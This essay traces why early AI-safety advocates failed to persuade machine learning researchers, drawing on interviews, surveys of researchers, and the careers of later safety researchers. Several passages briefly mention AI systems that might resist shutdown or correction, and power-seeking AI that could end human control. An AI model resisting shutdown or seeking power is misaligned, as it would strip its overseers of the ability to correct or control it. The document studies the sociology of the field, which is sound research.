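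Rewording the arguments would not have answered Legg's objection. He wrote that researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they would struggle to make one safe. They could usefully study some theoretical questions, but without a concrete understanding of AGI the analysis would be "very shaky". Cohen, who directed the School of Information at the University of Arizona, also thought that work on safety could go no further until AI could see, read and reason. Demski agreed that researchers had to start from a design for an AI system in order to design a safe one. Legg and Demski nevertheless wanted more money for safety, so they considered the problem important even though they found it poorly defined.

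Some of Kruel's earlier questionnaires ended with a question about idealised formal designs for AI, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that no computer could run. One reader had suggested the question partly to find out what the respondents knew. Another hoped it would make Kruel look like an insider, but a third warned that it would make him look like an outsider, because even fairly open-minded machine learning researchers thought AIXI was silly. Uther knew these designs well and concluded from them that AI is hard.

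### Fiction, and harm to the field

In Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* (2011), Littman said his group sometimes used robots to demonstrate its learning algorithms because non-technical people found a robot easier to appreciate than equations. He complained that after every demonstration someone asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He compared the question to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife, and said it ended all useful discussion of the research.

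His irritation came from audiences who had seen the films and had little to do with LessWrong. Even sober talk of dangerous machines would have had to overcome it, though the early community may still have made this harder with its talk of a coming Singularity. Uther rejected "Terminator" scenarios and thought real trouble would be more like the sorcerer's apprentice, where the servant follows orders with bad results. One LessWrong reader pointed out that this was much closer to the community's own view, and wished Kruel's emails had made that clearer.

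### The missing complaint about manner

None of the nine said that the community's manner put him off. But a comment under Kruel's second set of answers, probably by Kruel himself, passes on remarks that seem to come from researchers he had contacted. In one remark, the writer said that the forum's readers evidently thought him an idiot for answering the questions. In another, the writer joked that, given the comments, he might not post anything at all. A reader replied that the comments should be less negative. So the readers' manner did annoy at least one researcher, who mentioned it only after experiencing it.

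Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, gave the clearest account of a lost collaboration. Some years earlier, while looking for a logic that could serve as a foundation for reasoning, he read Yudkowsky's work, saw that they shared an interest, and emailed him. Yudkowsky explained the risk of extinction from AI over the phone and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, which ended any prospect of collaboration. He later joined MIRI, but Yudkowsky's fear of publication had delayed him by several years. Neither the essays nor the choice of problems had deterred him.

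Kruel's emails may also have recruited someone to the field. He reported that one professor had called the subject important and said he would now research it.

### Public dismissals, 2014 to 2016

Few AI researchers had to take a public position until 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk reached the newspapers. Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, said that worrying about AI risk was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Michael Littman, commenting for an article that asked what AI researchers thought of such warnings, called predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on people "simply not realistic" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*).

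Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had won the ImageNet contest, accepted that AI could do great harm but worked on it anyway. In a conversation reported in Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker* (2015), he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that the truth was "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A better essay on the danger would therefore have told him little that he didn't already believe.

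David Krueger's recollections, published in 2026, describe the same years from inside a deep learning lab. After taking Hinton's online course in late 2012, Krueger decided that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away instead of a century. He knew the arguments about extinction from what he calls obscure corners of the internet, and found them pretty good. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the best places in the world for deep learning, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. He expected to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about the risk. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it.

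When someone asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth. His colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had a view at all. This fits what Muehlhauser told Steinhardt about the researchers he had met. Researchers may have thought of many of their stated reasons only when asked, so those reasons may not be what had kept them away.

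Krueger recalls that after *Superintelligence* appeared, virtually every AI researcher he knew was annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He believes they took up the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio played down the danger in a Radio-Canada interview, saying that people read too much science fiction. He sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Around the same time, Bengio argued in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

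Krueger's case drew on the early community's work. He quoted passages from the institute's research priorities about AI systems that resist shutdown. The research priorities cited a paper on "corrigibility", the property of not resisting correction. He also referred his colleagues to Kruel's interviews for a wider range of expert opinion. By then the arguments had reached one of the field's central laboratories through a student who could discuss them in the field's own terms, but most of his colleagues still disagreed with him.

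Krueger says Bengio moved fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid, and thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it while the field dealt with more pressing problems. Adding Ng and Bengio, counted by his later position, to Kruel's nine makes eleven researchers. Eight of them said the danger was too distant to worry about yet, and five compared it to fiction.

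### What standing could achieve

Critics of the early community often suppose that a respected computer scientist would have succeeded where philosophers and bloggers failed. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, is close to a test case because he had none of the disadvantages that Muehlhauser had listed for MIRI. Russell spoke about the risk at a major AI conference in 2013, and in April 2014 he co-signed a newspaper article about it with Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark.

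In Krueger's part of the field, people dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher. GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", was the approach based on logic and hand-written rules that machine learning had displaced. Deep learning researchers had spent years as underdogs, and in 2014 they were starting to win. Russell, though eminent, had little authority with them on the future of their own methods.

This is one former student's memory of one circle, and Russell may have done better elsewhere. But it suggests that a messenger needed standing in deep learning as well as in academia. The early community had almost nobody with both before 2013. Krueger had the right training but was only a student, and the people with the most authority in the field, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, were all playing down the danger.

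By 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared and a leading machine learning conference had held a workshop on the subject, so Krueger could now tell strangers at conferences that he worked on AI safety without being mocked much. They listened politely and then described their own research. When he asked whether they worried that AI might kill everyone, they said they didn't really think about it. The work had become respectable, which probably made it easier for interested students to join, but most of the researchers he met remained uninterested.

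Littman also kept his opinion. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, jefftk (2017) found that he still did not consider work on long-term AI risk valuable and thought AGI was still very far off. By then, a version of the problem written for machine learning researchers had been available for a year.

In early 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed a much broader group of 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Gates recruited them by email, paid them, and spent 40 to 60 minutes on video with each, explaining why advanced AI might be hard to control and asking for their reactions. Many of the objections had also come up in Kruel's interviews. Some people did not expect AGI soon, while others thought developers would test a system before releasing it, or that humans would still be able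 to turn it off. These objections did not depend on the early community's style, because the researchers were responding to a patient conversation with a fellow academic rather than a forum essay. But the interviews took place at least seven years after the period in question, so they cannot show what a similar conversation would have achieved in 2010.

### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

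In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In other interviews that spring he said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had changed his view of neural networks. He said the models held far more knowledge than any person while using far fewer connections than a brain, and copies of the same model could share whatever each one learned. He had come to suspect that their way of learning was better than the brain's.

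Bengio has given a similar explanation. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he concluded that human-level AI could come much sooner than he had assumed, and that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. Neither man attributed his change of mind to hearing a better explanation of the argument, which Bengio had debated at length with Krueger about eight years earlier.

The earlier arguments may still have helped, because a person who has heard why a capable machine might resist shutdown can recognise the problem when such machines arrive. Bengio needed less explanation in 2023 because he had already heard the case. He then worked on how to present it, suggesting on his website that people judge the chances of a series of better-defined events that could lead to a catastrophe, rather than try to predict the catastrophe directly. He invited experts to fill in a poll that used this approach.

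Krueger noticed the same change among less famous researchers. Interest in making AI do what people intend grew quickly from about 2020, when language models had abilities that users struggled to draw out, and research on the problem became commercially useful. In 2021 and 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as he had began telling him they were worried about extinction. In his account, they were alarmed by how well the systems worked.

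Hinton and Bengio both signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Krueger says he initiated. Its single sentence called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. *Experts are highly concerned*, an online introduction to the subject, notes that the founders of all the main companies building the most advanced AI also signed. The statement contained no argument, so researchers could sign it without accepting anything else that MIRI or LessWrong had written. The signatures are good evidence that eminent people were by then willing to express the worry in public, but signing took little effort and didn't commit anyone to safety research.

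### How far to trust the stated reasons

Littman told Kruel that he had surveyed his colleagues about the future of AI while teaching at Princeton in 2001. He thought such surveys showed more about the researchers' state of mind than about whether their predictions were right. That caution applies to the reasons researchers gave for dismissing the arguments as well as to the dates they predicted.

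Researchers had an interest in sounding calm. A LessWrong commenter suspected that some of them answered Kruel as they would answer a journalist, saying whatever would reassure the public and protect their funding. Krueger thinks the leaders of deep learning did not want to hear that their success might be bad news when their methods had only just begun to work. Bengio has since said that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could do great harm, and that he had found it hard too. A researcher with such a motive can still sincerely believe that AGI is a century away, but has less reason to check whether that belief is right.

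Fear of what colleagues would think could also lead researchers to hide their agreement with the arguments. Krueger says that extinction was a taboo subject even in the early 2020s, when researchers who were worried about it would drop hints to see how others reacted. Some people who dismissed the subject in public in 2015 may have had private doubts, which might have been easier to admit if the AI risk community had been more respectable.

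Critics of the early community can fairly object that people put off by its style seldom say so. Someone who finds a website embarrassing closes it, and if its author later emails him, he ignores the email or politely gives another reason for dismissing the arguments. Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never answered. Others didn't reply either, and nobody knows why. So the zero in the last row of the table is weak evidence that the community's style did no harm.

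There is fairly strong evidence that the main obstacle among established researchers was disbelief that the technology was close, or a lack of interest in what would happen if it were. If the main obstacle had been the way the arguments were presented, their views should have changed when the presentation did. But Russell's authority did not impress Krueger's colleagues, the strangers he met at conferences stayed indifferent after the subject became respectable, and Littman had not changed his mind by 2017. Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds within months of seeing much better AI.

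It is much weaker evidence about students. An established professor was never a likely recruit, whoever approached him. The most plausible recruits were undecided people at the start of their careers, as Krueger was in 2012, and neither Kruel nor the newspapers had any reason to ask for their opinions.

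## Surveys of researchers and a test of which texts persuade them

Kruel's interviews record researchers' reasons but can't show how common each reason was, because he chose whom to write to and some of them never replied. Surveys of whole groups are better for that, and they can also help separate three groups that discussions of recruitment often conflate: researchers who had never met the arguments, those who had met them and disagreed, and those who had come to dislike the people making them. Better outreach might have reduced ignorance and a different style might have reduced dislike, but neither would have done much about informed disagreement.

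### Polls before 2015

AI researchers had opinions about dangerous machines long before LessWrong existed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

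They also report results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, where many prominent researchers voted on questions about the future. Of the 123 people who answered one question, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. The vote is useful support for the view that AGI simply seemed too remote, because it took place in the same year as MIRI's first Singularity Summit.

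Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad only |
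|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 21% | 8% |

The most cited authors are the most informative group here, because the people at the AGI conferences had already chosen to think about the subject. Those who replied saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and about one chance in five that it would turn out badly. They expressed much more worry than most of Kruel's respondents. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and the list covers all of AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what machine learning researchers in particular thought.

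In 2012, Müller and Bostrom, both FHI researchers, also tried to avoid putting people off. They coined a new term because they thought words such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions and could bias the replies. But their letter to the most cited authors undercut this precaution by telling them that the answers would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*.

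The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 other non-respondents, urging them to reply, to find out whether they felt the same. Three did reply. The two from the group of most cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's average, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

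### Etzioni's poll and Russell's answer to it

In *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, blamed alarming headlines on Bostrom's influence. He had asked senior researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

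These answers don't support the headline. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, and a person can expect it in 40 years and still think it dangerous. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and still considered it a danger. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had not addressed the argument that gave Bostrom's book its influence. The poll does show that a quarter of the senior researchers who replied rejected the premise, and better writing about the consequences of superintelligence would have done little to interest them.

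### What machine learning researchers made of Russell's argument

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers specifically. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and 352 replied (21%). The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, so a researcher who found AI risk ridiculous had no special reason to ignore it.

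A random subset of respondents read an excerpt from an argument that Russell had published online in 2014. He warned that a very capable machine gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", because it pursues the stated goal at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention. The respondents then said whether this was an important problem:

- 11% thought it was not a real problem;
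- 19% thought it real but unimportant;
- 31% thought it moderately important;
- 34% thought it important;
- 5% put it among the most important problems in the field.

After reading a one-page statement by Russell, a computer scientist, 70% of the published researchers surveyed said the problem was at least moderately important. Krueger remembered deep learning researchers dismissing Russell as a man from an older kind of AI, but only two years later the field's published researchers received his argument better than Krueger's recollection would suggest.

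Yet when Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% said less valuable or much less valuable, and only about 8% said more valuable. A large share of the respondents must have accepted the problem and still thought it could wait. The early community's style is hard to blame for this, because the respondents were judging Russell's words. The result also matches what Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in 2014 about researchers who would work on the same problem next whether AGI was near or far.

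The 8% gives the critics some support, however. If the same share held among all 1,634 authors, about 140 people thought Russell's problem deserved more effort than the rest of their field. By comparison, MIRI employed one full-time researcher at the end of 2013. Few of the 140 would have changed subject, since ticking a box requires no commitment and they had just read the case for the problem. But even one in ten would have been a large gain for so small a field.

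The survey is also less informative about the years before 2015 than its date suggests. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so about half had entered it around 2010 or later. Respondents had also spent less time in the field than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years against 11.1. They represent the young researchers whom the early community might have recruited near the end of the period fairly well, but not the people who could have read *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

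### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts, the forecasting group that Grace led, repeated the survey twice with questions that its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes as nearly identical. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the summer of 2022 they wrote to half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors and got 738 replies (17%). In October 2023 they added authors from four more venues and got 2,778 replies (15%).

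A dash in the table means that the published reports do not state a figure for that year.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 2016 to 2022 yes; 2022 to 2023 no |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | – | 54% | Almost certainly |
| Russell's problem is harder than others in AI | 33% | – | 57% | Almost certainly |
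| Respondent has thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI will arrive | 8% | – | 7.6% | No |
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | – | 48% | 38% | Yes |
| Concerns about future AI are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding AI research | – | 59% | 55% | No |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2016 to 2022 no; 2022 to 2023 yes |

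The question about the priority of safety research was answered by 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022. With samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 9 points, and the actual difference was 19. The 2-point rise the following year could easily be chance. The reports don't include the number of people who answered the Russell questions, but the 15-point rise in perceived importance would exceed sampling error unless fewer than about 45 people had answered in 2016. The fourth answer also appears as "an important problem" in the 2016 report and as "very important" in the later one. If the wording changed in the questionnaire too, the true rise was probably larger.

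Apart from sampling error, the results could be skewed if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who ask her for more work. She also complained that the survey left out conferences on AI and ethics. That is a fair criticism of a survey about AI's effects on society, but it matters less here because the early community's critics are mostly concerned with people who build learning systems.

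Most of the increase in support for safety research must have come from something other than researchers expecting advanced AI sooner. If they had ignored safety mainly because advanced AI seemed remote, support should have risen when their forecasts shortened. But support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date moved by only one year, and hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved by 13 years after ChatGPT appeared.

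Machine learning researchers had written about safety in their own terms during those six years, starting with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and this may have persuaded some of their colleagues. But many new people had also entered the field, and learning systems had begun to fail in public. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research, so someone could want more of it without sharing any of MIRI's fears. The figures are therefore evidence against distance from machine learning as the whole explanation, but they don't show how much a change of style contributed.

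The field did not come to agree either. In 2023 respondents still did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics. In that survey, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed, but only 327 of 6,323 people answered it.

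### How many had met the arguments

None of the polls before 2015 measured whether researchers knew the arguments they were rejecting. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine learning authors how much they had thought about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. A third answered "very little" or "a little", 28% "a moderate amount" and 39% "a lot" or "a great deal". Researchers can think about that date without knowing the argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off, so the share who knew the early community's case was probably smaller than the two-thirds who had given the date at least moderate thought.

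For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety concepts, common objections to the field, and their reactions to its arguments. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many did not know specific safety concepts. The answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts.

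Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start with clear concepts. His result fits that advice, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the reading may not have caused the worry. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their 2023 survey, which also compared respondents by how much they had thought about the effects of very capable machines. Their figures on this point are unusable anyway, because two of their tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, while in the other the median for such people is 5%.

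If many experts did not know these concepts in 2025, after a decade of papers, conferences and news coverage, researchers in 2010 are unlikely to have known them better. It is therefore doubtful that the forum's manner put off most of the field. The finding is stronger evidence against the community's choice of where to publish.

### How many disliked the source

These surveys had no question about whether researchers had read MIRI or LessWrong and been put off. On the closest question, the one about misunderstanding in the table above, 55% of the 671 people who answered in 2023 thought that concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 54% of those asked about Russell's problem put it in the top two categories of importance, many machine learning researchers seem to have believed both that the problem mattered and that the people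 worrying about AI didn't understand the technology.

That is roughly what the critics would expect if researchers were put off partly by who was making the argument. But the question referred only to "people", and a respondent in 2023 was more likely to be thinking of newspapers and the general public than of an Oxford philosopher or an essay from 2008. Etzioni's complaint about Bostrom is more specific, but it is one man's opinion, and he also had a substantive disagreement with Bostrom about dates.

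Measuring the effect of the source would require giving the same argument to two random groups, under different names or in different styles, and comparing their reactions. Grace and colleagues did something similar with forecasts in 2023. One random group estimated the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist by given years, and the other estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. The questions are logically equivalent, yet the first group's answers put an even chance 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away. The form of a question can therefore greatly change what machine learning researchers say about advanced AI, but this result doesn't show whether the form of an essay has a comparable effect on their interest in safety.

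### The comparison of texts

The closest thing to such an experiment is a pilot study that Vael Gates and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns ran in 2022. Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers earlier that year, and about half of them reported five or six months afterwards that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether written introductions could also change minds, and if so, which introductions.

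Gates and Burns randomly selected researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. They showed these researchers several introductions to AI safety, most of them short and written for a machine learning audience, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns report that the researchers preferred the texts aimed at their field, which were usually written by machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical than the others.

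One of the most popular was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who in 2014 had advised MIRI to start from the failures of current software. He argued that learning systems acquire new abilities and new kinds of failure as they grow, so researchers cannot assume future systems will behave like today's. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, both of Open Philanthropy, did badly. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had written a long report on whether AI systems that seek power could end human control of the world.

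This supports the critics on the point they care about most, because machine learning researchers did respond better to their own kind of writing. But we can't tell which feature of that writing they liked, because the popular texts differed from the unpopular ones in author, technical content, length and format. Carlsmith's report takes more than an hour to read, and one reader of the study doubted that many participants had finished it. One of the favourites was a recorded talk by Gates, and participants watched only the first 48 minutes.

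The texts also differed in their claims. Another reader pointed out that Cotra's and Carlsmith's essays were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. The participants may have preferred Steinhardt because he wrote like a colleague, or because he asked them to accept less. If they preferred him because he asked them to accept less, a gentler introduction might attract people to the wrong work, as critics of Muehlhauser's draft essay feared in 2014. A study of what readers like cannot show whether it would.

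*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* drew on 28 readers for most of the texts and 29 or 30 for a few. If half of 28 readers agree with an essay, the true share in the field could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Comparisons between texts are more reliable because largely the same people rated all of them, but only large differences in popularity deserve much trust. Gates and Burns also measured opinions straight after reading, which may be a poor guide to who would later switch research topics.

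It is hard to generalize from these 28 people to the machine learning researchers of 2010. Steinhardt could point to large language models whose new abilities his readers had seen. An equally skilled author writing for the same audience in 2010 would have had to describe systems that did not yet exist, which is largely what MIRI did. The unpopular essays of 2022 were also much more conventional than the early community's mailing lists and AI box games, so the old texts might have done even worse with such readers. Still, the study makes it likely that a technical introduction by a respected colleague, if somebody could have written one, would have done better than a philosophical one in 2010 too.

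## How the people who did join got there

Some of the students and young researchers the early community might have recruited did go into AI safety. Their careers show which people and texts reached them and how long they took to start research on learning systems.

Each of the ten researchers below has a dated record of contact with the arguments, such as a post, a job or a joint paper. The third column gives the latest year in which each could have first heard them. For example, someone who met MIRI's staff in 2013 had heard the arguments by then, and may have known them for much longer.

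| Researcher and training | Known route to the arguments | Knew them by | First well-known safety work in ML's own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, PhD on theoretical models of machine intelligence | Prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch | 2008 | 2017 |
| Paul Christiano, PhD in learning theory | LessWrong, then MIRI | 2011 | 2016 |
| David Krueger, master's degree in deep learning | Online writing | 2012 | 2018 |
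| Jacob Steinhardt, PhD in computer science | MIRI's website, effective altruism | 2013 | 2016 |
| Dario Amodei, PhD in physics | Effective altruism, MIRI | 2013 | 2016 |
| Victoria Krakovna, PhD in statistics | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 2017 |
| Owain Evans, PhD in philosophy | FHI | 2015 | 2016 |
| Jan Leike, PhD in computer science | Joint paper with MIRI researchers | 2016 | 2017 |
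| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, PhD in computer science | His supervisor, Stuart Russell | 2016 | 2016 |
| Rohin Shah, PhD in computer science | Effective altruism | 2017 | 2019 |

At least six of the ten (Legg, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei, Evans and Leike) had direct dealings with MIRI, LessWrong or FHI, so the early community did reach some technically trained people, though it may have put others off. The share for the whole field is probably lower, because people who posted on a forum left a dated record, which makes them easier to trace than people who heard about the problem from a colleague.

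The early community could hardly offer Hadfield-Menell's route. A professor who takes up a subject can bring doctoral students into it even if none of them reads a forum, but the community had almost no professors in computer science departments.

The first five people in the table all knew the arguments by 2013, but their first well-known work of this kind came out in 2016 or later. They took the problem seriously, so something else delayed them. Amodei has explained what delayed him.

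### Dario Amodei, who kept his distance

Amodei came to machine learning from the study of brains. He won a prize in 2011 for his doctoral thesis on neural circuits (Reid, 2024, *Dario Amodei*). He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had wanted to understand intelligence by understanding the brain. By the time he had finished his doctorate and a short research post, AI was working in a way it hadn't when he began, and he thought he might learn more by building parts of an intelligent system. He went to Baidu, where he helped lead a speech recognition project, and then to Google. He joined OpenAI in July 2016.

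He had known about the AI safety community for a while but wasn't "particularly happy with the way they were phrasing things". Its members discussed AGI in abstract terms, such as an agent's incentives and its utility function (a score for how much the agent values each outcome). He couldn't see what anyone was supposed to do with this, and he suspected it relied on assumptions nobody was discussing.

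Amodei's interest in safety grew out of speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech recognized American accents perfectly but did terribly with British or Indian ones. He disliked that it failed silently and at random, and he wanted general principles for preventing such failures rather than a separate fix for each product. Very few people seemed to be working on this.

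He blamed machine learning researchers too. He thought most of them believed AI safety was about malicious machines turning on their creators. Others knew better but feared that any talk of safety would encourage that idea.

Amodei's account is probably the critics' best evidence. He was able, he already cared about the problem, and he said that the way the community described the problem kept him away from its research. By 2017 he had a reason to stress the contrast, since he was hiring for a safety team that worked differently. But he had made much the same complaint to Yudkowsky in person in October 2013, so he didn't invent it afterwards.

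Even so, the community's manner cannot have kept him from safety work for more than about eighteen months of his time as a machine learning researcher. He said he had been in the machine learning community for about a year and a half when he and his colleagues decided to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Before that he was a biophysicist, and he changed fields because AI had begun to work. If MIRI had described the problem better in 2010, it might have interested him, but he had no machine learning experience to bring to it.

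Amodei also disagreed with MIRI about the danger itself, and better phrasing would not have removed that disagreement. He told Wiblin that an AGI could in principle destroy humanity, but he did not think this was the likely outcome or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem.

### Paul Christiano, who came through the forum

Christiano took the opposite route. He was active on LessWrong as a student, and in 2013 he was the lead author of a MIRI paper on how a system of logic could assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. Critics say this kind of formal problem kept technical people away. According to Filan (2021), Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then researched AI alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

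Christiano did not adopt MIRI's outlook. When Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, asked how he differed from MIRI's researchers, he said there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so he didn't assume that people who were unworried then would stay unworried as human-level AI came closer. Amodei, who kept away from MIRI's research, said Christiano was among those who had done most to encourage clear thinking about the problem and connect it with current AI. Christiano therefore helped make the subject usable for machine learning researchers after learning it on the forum that supposedly repelled them.

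People who wanted to follow Christiano had trouble finding out what he thought. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, estimates that in 2017 a newcomer who relied on public writing needed more than 200 hours to understand the field well enough to contribute, if they could do it at all. The field depended on private conversations with Christiano and a few people around MIRI. Evan Hubinger, later a researcher at Anthropic, said he first understood Christiano's research plan as a whole from a Q&A that someone else published in 2018. He said reading it was a major reason he came to work on the plan.

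Lightcone made this estimate while asking for donations, and it wanted credit for improving matters, but Shah's comments support the estimate. In 2020 he said that the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion that Lightcone also runs, had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. He also credited a cartoon series that MIRI researchers drew in 2018 with giving him some understanding of their agent foundations work. Shah was by then a safety researcher in Berkeley, where MIRI has its office. If he needed the cartoons to understand that work, a machine learning student elsewhere in 2012 had little chance of understanding it, even one who liked the style of the essays.

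### What first reached later recruits

Individual histories can't show how common each route was. The best figures come from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy invited people it thought were likely to do especially valuable work on humanity's long-term future, in AI safety, policy, biosecurity and other subjects. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% of respondents held or were studying for a doctorate and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

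The survey asked its 217 respondents how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including LessWrong's writing on rationality and Bostrom's on existential risk. Open Philanthropy found that:

- the median respondent was 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015;
- someone they knew personally played a part in 36% of cases;
- no single person had introduced more than two of them;
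- about 4% first met the ideas in a class, and all but one of those classes were in philosophy.

Only one respondent out of 217 had first heard of these ideas in a computer science class. This fits the critics' picture of a community that was absent from the places where machine learning students studied, and that absence lasted well beyond the early period. But the survey also covered fields other than AI safety, and someone heading for biosecurity had little reason to take a computer science class.

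Respondents listed the few things that had most increased their positive impact. Of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign from these lists, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to writing, and 10% to groups and forums. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings still ranked among the strongest influences, with LessWrong somewhat lower. The early community's texts clearly helped recruit some people, including many with technical degrees.

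The survey also let respondents say whether each of 34 organisations, works and meeting places had hindered them, or whether they felt negatively about it. Rose reports that items associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, tended to draw more negative answers than the rest, though some also had a fairly high positive effect overall. So the community's manner was unusually divisive even among people who joined. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the organisations on the list, could see who had written what, which may have discouraged some complaints.

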